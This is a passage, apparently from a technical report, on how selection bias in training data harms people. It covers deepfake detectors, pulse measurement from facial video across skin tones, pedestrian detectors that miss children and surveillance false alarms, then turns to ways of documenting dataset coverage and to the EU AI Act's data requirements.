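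After further training on more examples, the accuracy gap between videos with altered objects, places or bodies and other videos grew from 17.4% to 35.5%. Chandra and colleagues point out that most video detectors are designed on the assumption that any manipulation is in the face. The gap may also have grown simply because the training improved accuracy on the other videos.

A detector can do harm by accepting a fake or by rejecting real footage. If it accepts a fake, it can help a fraudster, or lead people to believe that a politician said something they never said or that a fabricated sexual video of someone is real. If it rejects real footage, a witness may not be believed, and the person shown doing wrong can cite the result as proof of innocence.

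The second harm can be common even when a detector recognises most real videos. On GenVideo, CoCoDetect recognised 84.8% of the real videos and 23.6% of the fakes. Suppose a newsroom used a detector with these error rates to check 1,000 videos, 50 of them fake. It would catch about 12 fakes, miss 38 and wrongly flag 144 real videos, so 92% of the videos it flagged would be real. Requiring stronger evidence before flagging a video would protect more real footage but let more fakes through.

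Selection bias may also affect whose footage a detector rejects as fake. The real videos in CoCoVideo are mostly high-quality clips of about five seconds. A witness's dark, shaky recording would look unlike most of the real videos in the detector's training data, although the researchers did not test such footage separately.

### Measuring the pulse from a face

Each heartbeat slightly changes the colour of the skin as blood flows through it. Remote photoplethysmography uses video of these changes to calculate heart rate. Its accuracy can look excellent when it is tested on a narrow group of people. *Facial video photoplethysmography for measuring average and quasi-instantaneous heart rate* describes a pilot study of mostly young, white people sitting at rest, in which every one-minute reading was within one beat per minute of the true value. The paper recommends further tests with more variety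 in age, skin tone and lighting.

Public datasets often can't show whether measuring heart rate from video works equally well for everyone. *SAMA* (2026) tested a new method on five public datasets that contain almost no dark-skinned participants. Only two participants had skin-type labels. The average error was 5.5 beats per minute for the one with lighter skin and 10.2 for the one with darker skin, but with one person of each type, the difference could have many other causes.

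The SAMA researchers also tried to estimate skin tone from the recordings, using a measure in which lower values mean darker skin. The median for one dataset was −46 degrees, which would indicate dark skin, but the participants were light-skinned and the videos were underexposed. Collectors therefore have to measure skin tone when they record a video, because nobody can reliably recover it afterwards.

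Even a balanced dataset might not give equal accuracy, because darker skin also weakens the pulse signal. Melanin, the pigment that makes skin dark, absorbs light travelling to the blood vessels and back to the camera. Reflections from the skin's surface stay just as strong, so the pulse is harder to separate from them.

The most informative study of this problem is Google's *Passive Heart Rate Monitoring During Smartphone Use in Everyday Life* (Liao, Di Achille and colleagues, 2025). The researchers developed PHRM, a system that records a person's face for eight seconds after they unlock their phone, and deliberately recruited many people with dark skin. In the main test, 101 people used their own phones as usual while wearing a chest strap that measured their heart rate. Participants rated their own skin tone on the Monk scale, from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest).

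| Skin tone | People | Videos that gave a reading | Average error per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light (1–4) | 37 | 58% | 5.0% |
| Medium (5–7) | 27 | 45% | 5.1% |
| Dark (8–10) | 37 | 25% | 7.8% |

*Passive heart-rate monitoring during smartphone use in everyday life* (Liao, Di Achille and colleagues, 2026), the version published in *Nature*, reports slightly different totals for the whole project, with 485 people for developing the system and 211 for testing it.

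Liao and colleagues describe the readings as equitable because every group's average error was below 10% and the differences between groups were within a limit they had set in advance. But these errors cover only the readings that PHRM kept. PHRM discards a reading when its confidence is too low, and the researchers had chosen the cutoff on separate data so that the groups' errors would differ by less than three percentage points. The similar errors are therefore partly a result of this cutoff, and much of the inequality shows up as missing readings instead.

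Those gaps matter because PHRM needs at least 20 readings in a day to estimate a person's resting heart rate, and a rise in that rate can be a warning sign of heart disease. At the success rates in the table, a person with light skin needs about 35 videos to get 20 readings, while a person with dark skin needs 80. The participants recorded about 231 videos a day, which was usually enough. A commercial app that recorded fewer videos to save battery could leave many dark-skinned users without an estimate. The study measured heart rates and did not follow anyone's medical care, so this harm is possible but not documented.

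A shortage of dark-skinned people in the training data is unlikely to be the main cause of the remaining gap. They made up 22% of participants in the laboratory data and 38% in the data from everyday life. The weaker signal is a more likely explanation. Liao and colleagues also couldn't rule out differences between the groups in phones, lighting or physical activity. In their laboratory test, the error for dark skin was highest under incandescent bulbs, which give off little of the green light best for detecting a pulse.

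Selection may still explain part of the much larger gap in earlier systems. Liao and colleagues cite a 2020 analysis in which the average error was about 3.4 beats per minute for most skin types and 13.6 for the darkest. PHRM's error for the dark-skinned group in everyday use was 5.8. The two studies used different people and cameras, so the improvement can't be credited to the training data alone.

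Google later made a fairer comparison by testing PHRM and 15 published models on the same videos. *Towards passive heart health monitoring via smartphone camera* (Teasley and Poh, 2026) reports that PHRM was the most accurate and the only one with an average error below 10% in every group. However, PHRM also had a different design and more training data than the other models. To isolate the effect of selection, the researchers could retrain PHRM with its dark-skinned participants replaced by an equal number of light-skinned ones.

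Data from the missing groups is useful for testing even when it can't remove the gap. *Evaluation of biases in remote photoplethysmography methods* tested earlier methods on 140 people, 44 from India and 96 from Sierra Leone. According to Liao and colleagues, the mean error was about one beat per minute, but the standard deviation was 11. The mean error can be close to zero even when individual errors are large, because overestimates and underestimates cancel out.

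### Pedestrians and road cameras

Driver-assistance systems and self-driving cars use cameras to find pedestrians, and a car may not brake for someone it hasn't detected. The clearest difference in detection is between children and adults. *Bias Behind the Wheel* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2023) tested eight pedestrian detectors on street images containing 19,524 adults and 591 children. On average, the detectors missed 23.75% of the adults and 43.89% of the children.

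The detectors' miss rate was 20.14 percentage points higher for children than for adults, which means they missed children 85% more often. Others often quote this result as children being missed 20% more often. *Effects of Biases in Geometric and Physics-Based Imaging Attributes on Classification Performance* (2025), for example, gives the figure as "around 20% higher" without explaining that the difference is absolute. It also attributes the result to biases in pedestrian datasets, but Li, Chen and colleagues did not examine the detectors' training data.

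Miss rates varied widely between detectors. Cascade RCNN, a general object detector, missed 5.1% of adults and 26.6% of children. PRNet, designed for detecting pedestrians, missed 44.7% of adults and 61.3% of children. All eight detectors missed significantly more children than adults. At night, the average miss rates rose to 37.7% for adults and 63.2% for children.

These results are for single images. A car's camera records many frames a second, so a detector that misses a child in one frame may find the child in the next. But misses are far from independent, because a child who is small or badly lit in one frame will usually look much the same in the next. If they were independent, a detector with a 44% miss rate would miss a child in ten consecutive frames only about 0.03% of the time. The study's single-image miss rates therefore aren't enough to work out how often a car would fail to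 notice a child.

*Age and gender bias in pedestrian detection algorithms* (2019) found that all 24 of the best methods it tested missed children more often than adults, and it gives two plausible explanations. The first is that selection bias leaves few children in the training data, because they are a minority of the population (about 18% in France at the time) and many are in school when collectors film the streets during working hours. The second is that children are harder to detect because they are smaller and more likely to run, play or bend down.

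Children made up only 3% of the labelled pedestrians in the images used by Li, Chen and colleagues. The training data may have a similar shortage, but the researchers suggest size as the likely reason children go undetected. They found that children and undetected pedestrians both tend to occupy small areas of the image. This supports their explanation but doesn't rule out a shortage of children in the training data as a cause.

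Li, Chen and colleagues also checked whether the imbalance in their test images distorted the result. They randomly removed up to 80% of the adults, and the gap in miss rates between children and adults barely changed. This makes the miss rates more credible, but it doesn't show what caused the gap, because removing test images doesn't change the data the detectors were trained on. A better test of the cause would compare children with adults who appear equally tall in the image. If the detectors still missed more of the children, size alone could not explain the gap.

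Under-represented groups do not always have higher error rates. In the same study's one dataset with skin-tone labels, the detectors missed 30.2% of light-skinned pedestrians and 29.7% of dark-skinned pedestrians, even though far fewer of the pedestrians were dark-skinned. *Beyond Overall Accuracy* (2025), however, cites earlier research that found higher miss rates for darker skin. The result may depend on the detectors and the images.

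### Surveillance alarms

A surveillance system can also harm people by raising a false alarm. If a developer trains a weapon detector on staged footage of people holding guns but includes few people holding umbrellas or phones, the detector may learn that any dark object held at arm's length is a gun. Torralba and Efros called this kind of gap negative-set bias. Police who respond to the alarm may confront an innocent person they believe is armed.

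A false alarm by itself doesn't show that the training data was at fault. In a hypothetical school, 200 cameras each send a gun detector one frame a second for ten hours a day. The detector checks 7.2 million frames a day, so even an error rate of one in a million would cause about seven false alarms daily. Since people rarely bring guns to school, nearly every alarm would be false, however carefully the developer had chosen the training videos.

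To find out whether selection bias contributed to a false alarm, an investigator would need the training footage. They could then film people holding objects that appear in the footage and similar objects that don't, in the same places and with the same cameras. A higher false-alarm rate for the objects missing from the footage would suggest that selection bias contributed. The investigator would also need to find out who checked the alarm before anyone acted on it, because a careful operator can stop a model's mistake from leading to a confrontation.

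### Who appears in generated video

A prompt such as "a surgeon talks to a patient" doesn't specify the surgeon's sex, ethnicity or age, so the generator has to fill them in. If most surgeons in its training videos are men, it will probably show mostly men. Zeng and colleagues trained image generators whose pictures likewise reflected the collections used for training.

Any harm from showing surgeons as men comes from the pattern across many videos, since no single video of a male surgeon is wrong. If a publisher makes hundreds of educational clips in which wheelchair users appear only as patients, viewers may come to see them only in that role. Checking each clip for visual errors would not reveal the problem, because the people in it will look realistic.

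An auditor has to generate many videos from the same prompt and count who appears in them. If 70 out of 100 videos show a male surgeon, the margin of error is about 9 percentage points. With only ten videos, it would be about 28 points. The auditor should then compare the result with the share of men among real surgeons to see whether the generator misrepresents the profession. The auditor should also compare it with the share of men among surgeons in the training videos. If 70% of the surgeons in the training videos are men but 95% of the generated ones are, the generator has exaggerated the imbalance in its data.

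Outsiders usually can't make the last comparison for commercial generators, because the training data is secret. They also can't infer it from the output, since a developer may tune the model after training or add details to users' prompts. Balancing the dataset as a whole may not remove the bias, because a collection with equal numbers of men and women, like Ryu and Han's, could still show nearly all its surgeons as men and nearly all its nurses as women.

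### Attributing a harm to selection

Researchers need three kinds of evidence to attribute a difference in error between groups to selection bias. The first is the composition of the training data, including how many examples it has of the affected group. The second is the model's error for each group, measured on enough people and under similar conditions. The third is a comparison in which only the data changes, usually by retraining the model.

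None of the studies of fake videos, pulses or pedestrians described here has all three kinds of evidence: the composition of the data, the errors for each group, and the results of retraining on a different mix of people. Liao and colleagues report the composition of their data and the errors by skin tone, but they did not retrain the system. Li, Chen and colleagues measured only the errors.

Chandra and colleagues come closest to showing that the detector did worse on diffusion-generated videos because its training data lacked them. The gap shrank after further training on a collection that included such videos, but that collection also contained many other new kinds of fake and real video, which may also have helped. A matched test would train one copy of the detector with diffusion videos and another with the same number of other circulating videos.

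The experiment by Duan and colleagues, which compared adding rare scenes with adding the same number of common ones, has all three kinds of evidence. But it tested how well models recognize actions in unusual places and did not examine harm to people.

Researchers could use the same design to study why detectors miss children on roads. They would train one detector several times on the same number of pedestrians, with children making up 3%, 10% or 20%, and test every version on the same children and adults. Suppose the gap between the miss rates for children and adults fell from 20 percentage points to 12 as the share of children rose. A shortage of children in the training data would account for at least 8 points of the original gap. The remaining 12 could come from children's size and movement, or from kinds of children still missing from the training data, such as those in wheelchairs.

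Such an experiment would explain the detector's error. To explain a particular accident, investigators would also need the car's recordings to establish that the detector missed the child and that the car would otherwise have stopped in time.

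## Why it is hard to say which videos a dataset covers

Researchers who suspect that a dataset shows too few children can test whether that shortage causes a pedestrian detector's errors. To find gaps that nobody suspects, a developer would have to list every attribute of a video that affects the model's answer, then state which values and combinations of values the dataset contains.

### Attributes missing from the list

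Datasets often leave out attributes that matter. The public datasets used to measure heart rate from faces mostly lack skin-type labels, and researchers could not recover skin tone from underexposed video afterwards. Researchers notice other attributes only after a model fails. The team that studied fish in a trawl did not know that the digits of the time stamp mattered until their networks responded to them.

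*A survey of Identification and mitigation of Machine Learning algorithmic biases* (2022) describes an easily missed attribute of images in EuroSAT, a set of 27,000 small satellite images labelled with ten kinds of land cover. About 3% of the images have a bluish tint caused by uncommon atmospheric conditions. These images are harder to classify than the others, and the tint can make a classifier mistake land for water. A developer listing the attributes of satellite images would probably include season and cloud cover, but might not include a rare tint.

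*Probing the Effect of Selection Bias on Generalization* (Tsotsos and Luo, 2021) argues that the full set of attributes may be unknowable, and that no learning method can determine in advance how many there are. Researchers can also measure a difference between datasets before they can name it. In the dataset-naming test, networks could identify which dataset a picture came from, but researchers still disagree about how.

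### How combinations multiply

Suppose a developer does have a complete list of ten attributes, such as lighting, camera height and type of room, with five possible values for each. That gives 5¹⁰, or 9,765,625, combinations. A million clips could cover about 10% of them if no two clips shared a combination, but real clips cluster in the common combinations and would cover far fewer. Two more attributes would raise the total to about 244 million combinations, more than the number of clips in NVIDIA's filtered collection.

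Many empty cells do no harm. Some describe impossible scenes, such as a snowstorm in a bathroom, and a model may handle others by combining what it learned from neighbouring cells. But it is hard to tell which empty cells are harmless without testing them.

A modest dataset could include every pair of attribute values, since ten attributes with five values each have only 1,125 such pairs. But covering every pair doesn't guarantee good results on larger combinations, as the tests with falling objects showed.

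Covering each attribute separately guarantees even less. Suppose half of a fall detector's training clips come from ceiling cameras by day and the other half from shelf cameras by night. The dataset covers both camera positions and both types of lighting, but it has no clips from ceiling cameras at night. The convex-hull condition from the experiments with colliding balls is stricter because it considers attributes together, but developers can apply it only to attributes they have listed and measured.

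### A domain that can be listed

Tsotsos and Luo used a thought experiment to examine the effect of a gap when the attributes are known. They chose LEGO bricks because public catalogues list the shapes and colours. In their scenario, bricks on a conveyor belt pass under a fixed camera, and a network sorts them to fill orders such as "all yellow bricks with fewer than six studs". The lighting is constant and the bricks never overlap. With 6,800 pieces in production (counting each colour separately), an average of three stable poses per piece and 72 orientations on the belt, there are 1,468,800 possible images.

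In the scenario, about 18 of every million bricks fail the manufacturer's own quality check, so Tsotsos and Luo require the network's error rate to stay below 0.0018%. They assume that a network trained on every image meets this standard. They then suppose that it still does after being retrained without one value of one attribute, and work out what would have to be true for that to happen.

Rouhani and Tsotsos later extended the work in *Effects of Biases in Geometric and Physics-Based Imaging Attributes on Classification Performance*. The table gives their estimates.

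| Left out of training | Bricks assumed to be misclassified | Estimated error |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | None beyond the permitted error | 0.0018% |
| Red, blue or yellow | All bricks of that colour | 16.7% |
| Green, black or white | None | 0.0018% |
| One stable pose | 132 pieces unlike any other | 12.0% |
| One size (number of studs) | All bricks of that size | 1.9% |
| One category of shape | All bricks in the smallest category | 0.65% |
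| One orientation on the belt | None | 0.0018% |

A missing orientation adds nothing to the estimated error, because a developer can rotate existing images to fill the gap. This doesn't work for a missing pose, because rotating an image can't reveal the underside of a brick.

The distinction between colours is the weakest part of the argument. It depends on red, blue and yellow being primary colours, as they are in paint, which a network can't assemble from others. But a digital image stores red, green and blue, and yellow is a mixture of red and green. A network might well fail to name yellow if it had never received an example with that label, but the same would apply to green.

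Two of the other estimates also need correcting. The 12% for a missing pose is too high because it counts the 132 unusual pieces as wrong in all three poses, although only one pose is missing. Counting only that pose gives about 4%. The estimate for shape is too low because it counts only one pose per piece. Counting all three gives 1.9%.

Even with these corrections, the network falls short. With one size missing, for example, it would have to classify about 999 of every 1,000 unseen bricks correctly to stay within the permitted error. Whether a gap is acceptable therefore depends on how much error the task allows as well as on the data. An error of 2% could be acceptable in a photo-sorting app, but it is too high for this sorting line.

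### Tests with rendered bricks

Rouhani and Tsotsos then tested real networks on computer-generated images. They rendered 837 brick models in 21 colours and three poses from 81 camera angles, about 4.3 million images in all. For each test, they removed some values of one attribute from the training data and trained three networks (VGG16, YOLOv8 and a vision transformer) to identify the brick model. They compared accuracy on images with the removed values to accuracy on a control set of held-out images that, like the training data, lacked those values.

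In each cell below, the first figure is for the control set and the second is for the missing values.

| Missing from training | VGG16 | YOLOv8 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bricks lying on their side | 90% → 8% | 64% → 4% | 89% → 3% |
| Colours mostly close to red | 82% → 33% | 62% → 20% | 58% → 2% |
| A tenth of the brick models | 80% → 68% | 77% → 63% | 87% → 77% |
| Four sizes of rectangular brick | 97% → 97% | 92% → 78% | 92% → 55% |
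| Nine camera angles in the middle of the range | 73% → 79% | 70% → 80% | 92% → 97% |

The control scores look like those of ordinary held-out tests, and a reader could not predict the failures in the first two rows from them. VGG16 identified 90% of bricks in familiar poses and 8% of those lying on their side. The colour result is also striking, because a brick's colour is irrelevant to which model it is. A developer could convert the images to grey, but would first have to know that colour was a problem.

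The scores for brick models and sizes instead measure how easily the networks adapted to the missing bricks. A network can't identify a class that was missing from its training data, so Rouhani and Tsotsos trained the networks further on the full data before testing them. They conclude that the networks could not generalise to new sizes, but VGG16's score did not drop in that test.

The missing camera angles did not hurt performance, apparently because other bricks in the collection have sloping and curved surfaces that look similar from other angles. When Rouhani and Tsotsos repeated the test with only rectangular bricks, YOLOv8 scored 99% on the control images and 66% on the missing angles. A list of missing values therefore isn't enough to predict the errors.

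Missing poses and colours hurt performance the most and missing angles the least, which broadly fits the thought experiment. The tests don't show whether a gap would make a network that met the standard fall below it, because none of the networks met the standard even without gaps. Even the best control score in the table means an error rate of 3%, more than a thousand times the permitted rate.

### From images to video

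Videos vary in every way that still images do, and also in the order and speed of events. Suppose each clip shows a brick rolling from one resting position to another. With three poses and 72 orientations, the brick can start in any of 216 positions and end in any of 216. This raises the number of cases from about 1.5 million images to 317 million clips, before counting differences in the brick's speed or path.

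Video can also fill some gaps, because a brick that rolls over shows several of its sides. A model might learn what the underside looks like from a clip that begins with the brick upright, but only if the collectors filmed rolling bricks. Real scenes are much harder to list than these examples because objects hide one another, light comes from several directions and the camera may move.

What counts as in-distribution is also less clear for video than for images. Vaseqi and Clark point out that image benchmarks usually separate familiar from unfamiliar data by one chosen factor, such as artistic style, colour or background. Videos in a collection already vary in light, background, movement and viewpoint, often within a single clip. Someone wearing a camera may walk from a bright kitchen into a dark garden, so a label of "indoor" or "outdoor" would describe only part of the recording.

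The training data can therefore cover a kind of change in one case but not in another. According to Vaseqi and Clark, coverage depends on whether the data sufficiently represents a factor and its interaction with other factors over time, but there is no agreed threshold for "sufficiently". A single clip of a garden at dusk puts such scenes in the dataset, but a model may learn very little from it.

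Vaseqi and Clark's shift score compares visual features, so it doesn't need a list of attributes, but somebody still has to work out what the features represent. They looked at sample clips and attributed the high score for India to kitchen walls, utensils and layouts, and the score for the Facebook Reality Labs office to its background objects and bright, constant light. These explanations are plausible, but a person looking at frames is unlikely to notice a difference in the timing of movements.

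### Written documentation

Developers can at least record what they know about a dataset in a datasheet, a format that Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed in 2018. Its standard questions cover why and how the data was collected, including whether the dataset is a sample of a larger set and, if so, whether it is representative. Good answers can prevent obvious misuse. For example, a developer who reads the Ego4D team's account of its participants and camera batteries will know not to expect many large public events in the videos.

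Rouhani and Tsotsos propose a more specific document called a Bias Breakdown. It starts from David Sackett's 1979 catalogue of biases in medical research, which lists 56 kinds, including 22 in the selection of a study's sample. For each relevant kind of bias, the developer states which attributes they evaluated, which ones can't vary by design, and how the gaps affect the required performance. The developer also lists what they did not evaluate and estimates the effect.

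The completed example for LEGO bricks covers size, shape, colour, orientation and pose one at a time, but lists their combinations as not evaluated and describes the combined effects as "less predictable". A developer is unlikely to document such combinations for millions of web videos when the example doesn't do so for toy bricks under fixed lighting.

Documentation also depends on what its writer notices. A collector who has never thought about camera height will not mention it, and a reader can't tell whether the collector checked an unmentioned attribute or overlooked it. Requiring collectors to list the attributes they did not evaluate helps, but only with attributes that somebody has thought of.

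### A stated operating domain

A developer can restrict where people may use the system instead of describing everything in the data. Developers of automated vehicles, for example, state an *operational design domain*, the conditions in which the driving system is meant to work, such as motorways in daylight without snow. The developer then has to show that the data covers those conditions. The same approach would suit a fall detector approved only for ceiling cameras in single bedrooms.

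Parthasarathy and Johansson (2020), in *Does the dataset meet your expectations?*, give a method for comparing a dataset with a statement of what it should contain. They accept that the true target distribution may be unknowable, and ask engineers to declare the minimum range of each attribute that the data should cover. For a self-driving car, engineers might declare that the data should include school zones, so a dataset of motorway scenes would fail the comparison.

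Their demonstration uses 50,000 hand-drawn circles and squares. The declared range includes shapes 30 to 120 pixels across, in all positions where they fit on the canvas and at a wide range of brightness. For each attribute, let R_S be the set of values found in the dataset and R_T the set of values the engineers declared. The mismatch is

V = length of the values in only one of the two sets / length of the values in either set

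V is 0 when the two ranges are identical and 1 when they don't overlap. Parthasarathy and Johansson make it negative when the dataset covers the declared range and extends beyond it. A dataset with shapes from 80 to 120 pixels across, for example, would lack 50 pixels of a 90-pixel range, so V would be 0.56. The actual drawings gave values between 0.4 and 1, because most were large, bright and in the centre of the canvas.

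The calculation is simple, but it ignores how often each value occurs, and Parthasarathy and Johansson acknowledge that this makes it incomplete. It also treats each attribute separately, so a dataset of small shapes on the left and large shapes on the right could score perfectly for size and nearly perfectly for position, but contain no large shapes on the left.

A stated domain can also omit a condition that turns out to matter. If the statement for the fall detector doesn't mention mirrors, a bedroom with a large mirror is within the domain, even if no training clip contains one. If conditions change during use, the system needs a way to detect that it has left its domain and a safe way to respond. For example, a car that enters fog on a motorway can't simply stop in its lane.

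This approach does little for general-purpose video generators, because people value them for accepting almost any request. A developer could, for example, state that a generator is unsuitable for predicting accidents, but this would still leave an enormous range of permitted prompts.

### Searching for groups of errors

Another option is to look for what a model's mistakes have in common. *TROVE* (Varma, Delbrouck and colleagues, 2025) automates this for models that match videos with text. It needs a trained model and labelled validation videos, but nobody has to label the scenery or objects in them.

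TROVE repeats each frame to make a motionless clip and uses the model itself to turn that clip into a list of numbers. It then groups frames with similar numbers. One group might consist mostly of frames with trees. For each group and each action, it calculates two scores:

error score = accuracy on clips without such frames − accuracy on clips with them

static score = average confidence in the wrong answer when the model receives only a frozen frame

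The static score uses only clips of that action that the model got wrong. A high value suggests that the frozen scene is enough to produce the mistake. TROVE adds the two scores and ranks the groups. Suppose a model recognises "swinging on something" in 80% of clips without trees and 50% of clips with them. If its average confidence in its wrong answers on the frozen frames is 0.6, the total is (0.8 − 0.5) + 0.6 = 0.9.

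To test TROVE against known answers, Varma and colleagues trained 101 models on clips of a moving circle. They added a red background, a red rectangle or a red circle mostly to clips where the circle moved south, so that the models would learn the wrong cue. Between 97.8% and 100% of the 100 frames TROVE ranked highest contained the added cue, depending on its type. The next-best method overall, which ranks frames by the model's confidence, scored between 57.9% and 95.6%. Varma and colleagues report that TROVE improved on that method by 28.6% overall.

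On Kinetics-400, TROVE found between 36 and 116 biases toward static cues in each of six video models. One of them, VideoCLIP-XL, did badly on "sticking tongue out" when a baby was visible, giving answers such as "baby waking up" or "carrying baby". Varma and colleagues used a separate object detector to find the babies and confirmed that accuracy was 15.4 points lower when one appeared. TROVE found an average of 134.5 biases in four models designed for single images, compared with 84.5 in the video models. This fits the expectation that image models rely more on static cues, although nobody knows the true number of biases in any of these models.

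Knowing about the biases may also help correct them. Varma and colleagues learned new text prompts from validation clips that contained the problem features, without retraining the model. With these prompts, VideoCLIP-XL's top five answers included the right action in 94.4% of test clips from the affected classes, up from 51.7%. Across all test clips with those features, the figure rose from 82.2% to 86.7%. Some of the gain may come from learning prompts on any labelled clips from the same dataset, even ones without the problem features.

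TROVE can only find features that appear in the validation videos. If none of them shows a frisbee player on a soccer field, there is no group of such frames to examine. Developers often take validation videos from the same collection as the training videos, in which case both sets have the same gaps. Because TROVE looks for static features, it could also miss an error caused by an unusual speed or order of events.

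Rare features are hard to judge even when they appear. If only five clips of an action contain a mirror, one extra mistake changes the accuracy on them by 20 percentage points. A person also has to interpret each group of frames. A group that seems to be about trees may depend on daylight instead, in which case collecting more clips with trees would not solve the problem.

### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

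Even if nobody can list a dataset's gaps in advance, software could still flag unfamiliar videos as they arrive. Many detectors use the recogniser's confidence, on the assumption that it will be lower for unfamiliar videos.

Parthasarathy and Johansson used this approach to examine the drawings without relying on size or position labels. They trained networks to distinguish the hand-drawn circles from the squares, then drew new shapes by computer across the whole declared range. For each new shape, they calculated the network's certainty:

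certainty = the larger of exp(F₁/T) and exp(F₂/T), divided by their sum

F₁ and F₂ are the network's raw scores for "circle" and "square". T is a *temperature* that spreads the results out, which is useful because neural networks tend to be overconfident. For example, at T = 1, raw scores of 12 and 2 give a certainty of 0.99995, and scores of 8 and 2 give 0.998. At T = 4, the certainties are 0.92 and 0.82, so the difference is easier to use.

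The best networks reached an AUC of about 0.85 at separating shapes with familiar attributes from shapes with attributes missing from the data. The team then estimated how much each attribute contributed to the networks' certainty, which roughly showed the sizes, positions and brightness levels in the original drawings. This nearly describes the collected subclass without labelling the data. But the method needs a simulator that can vary every listed attribute, which is easy to build for circles and very hard for home videos.

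A detector with an AUC of 0.85 might catch about 79% of unfamiliar clips while flagging 25% of familiar ones. If unfamiliar clips were rare, most alarms would be false, as with the school gun detector, and people would soon stop checking them.

Better detectors would reduce this problem, but a clip can share the features a model has learned and still be outside its training data. A recogniser that has learned to identify soccer by the grass would probably label a frisbee player on a soccer field as soccer with high confidence, because it hasn't learned the movements that make the clip unusual. A detector that relies on the recogniser's confidence or internal features would miss such clips too, so it is least useful for the shortcuts that selection bias creates.

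A dataset may also include every object in a clip but never show them together, or include similar frames but not in the same sequence. For example, a fall detector's training data may show people standing and people lying on a yoga mat, but no one falling. Each frame of a real fall could then resemble a training frame, and a detector that checks frames separately would probably miss the fall.

Detectors can also flag clips for differences that don't affect the action in them, such as a new watermark or an unusual resolution. An unfamiliar clip is therefore not necessarily more likely to cause a mistake, and developers need labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar clips to find out how closely unfamiliarity and mistakes are related.

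### What EU law asks for

The EU's AI Act sets data requirements for systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that identify people remotely by their faces. Under Article 10, the data used to train, validate and test such a system must be relevant, "sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the system's intended purpose. The data must also reflect the geographical, contextual, behavioural or functional setting in which people will use the system, as far as its purpose requires. Developers must examine the data for possible biases and identify gaps that would prevent compliance.

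These duties don't apply yet. *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (National Law Review, July 2026) reports that an amendment moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses that the Act lists, such as certain kinds of biometric identification, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already fall under EU safety laws, such as machinery.

Article 53 of the EU AI Act requires providers of general-purpose AI models, which can include large video generators, to publish a "sufficiently detailed summary" of their training content, following a template from the EU's AI Office. The summary describes the data mainly by type and source. Knowing that much of the footage came from YouTube would help a copyright holder decide what to ask next, but readers could not tell from this how many clips show a dimly lit kitchen or a failed skateboarding stunt.

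A developer can probably comply with Article 10 without specifying the collected subclass completely. The Act requires data to be "sufficiently representative" in view of the intended purpose, which is a lower standard than complete coverage. The maker of a fall detector could state which rooms and cameras the detector is meant for, list the attributes that seem relevant, and report the error for each important combination. A regulator could check that work even if the list is incomplete.

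But compliance would not prove that the data has no harmful gaps. The Act sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently", and a developer can't report a gap that nobody has recognised. A developer can make the duty easier to meet by narrowing the intended purpose, but this protects people only if customers keep to that purpose.

A regulator would learn most from a test on video that an independent team collected in the intended setting. For the fall detector, the team could record in a random sample of the care homes that will use it, at random times of day, with the residents' consent. This sample could include conditions that nobody listed, such as mirrors or odd lighting, but it could still miss rare ones. If one room in 1,000 has a feature that makes the detector fail, a random sample of 100 rooms has about a 90% chance of including no such room.
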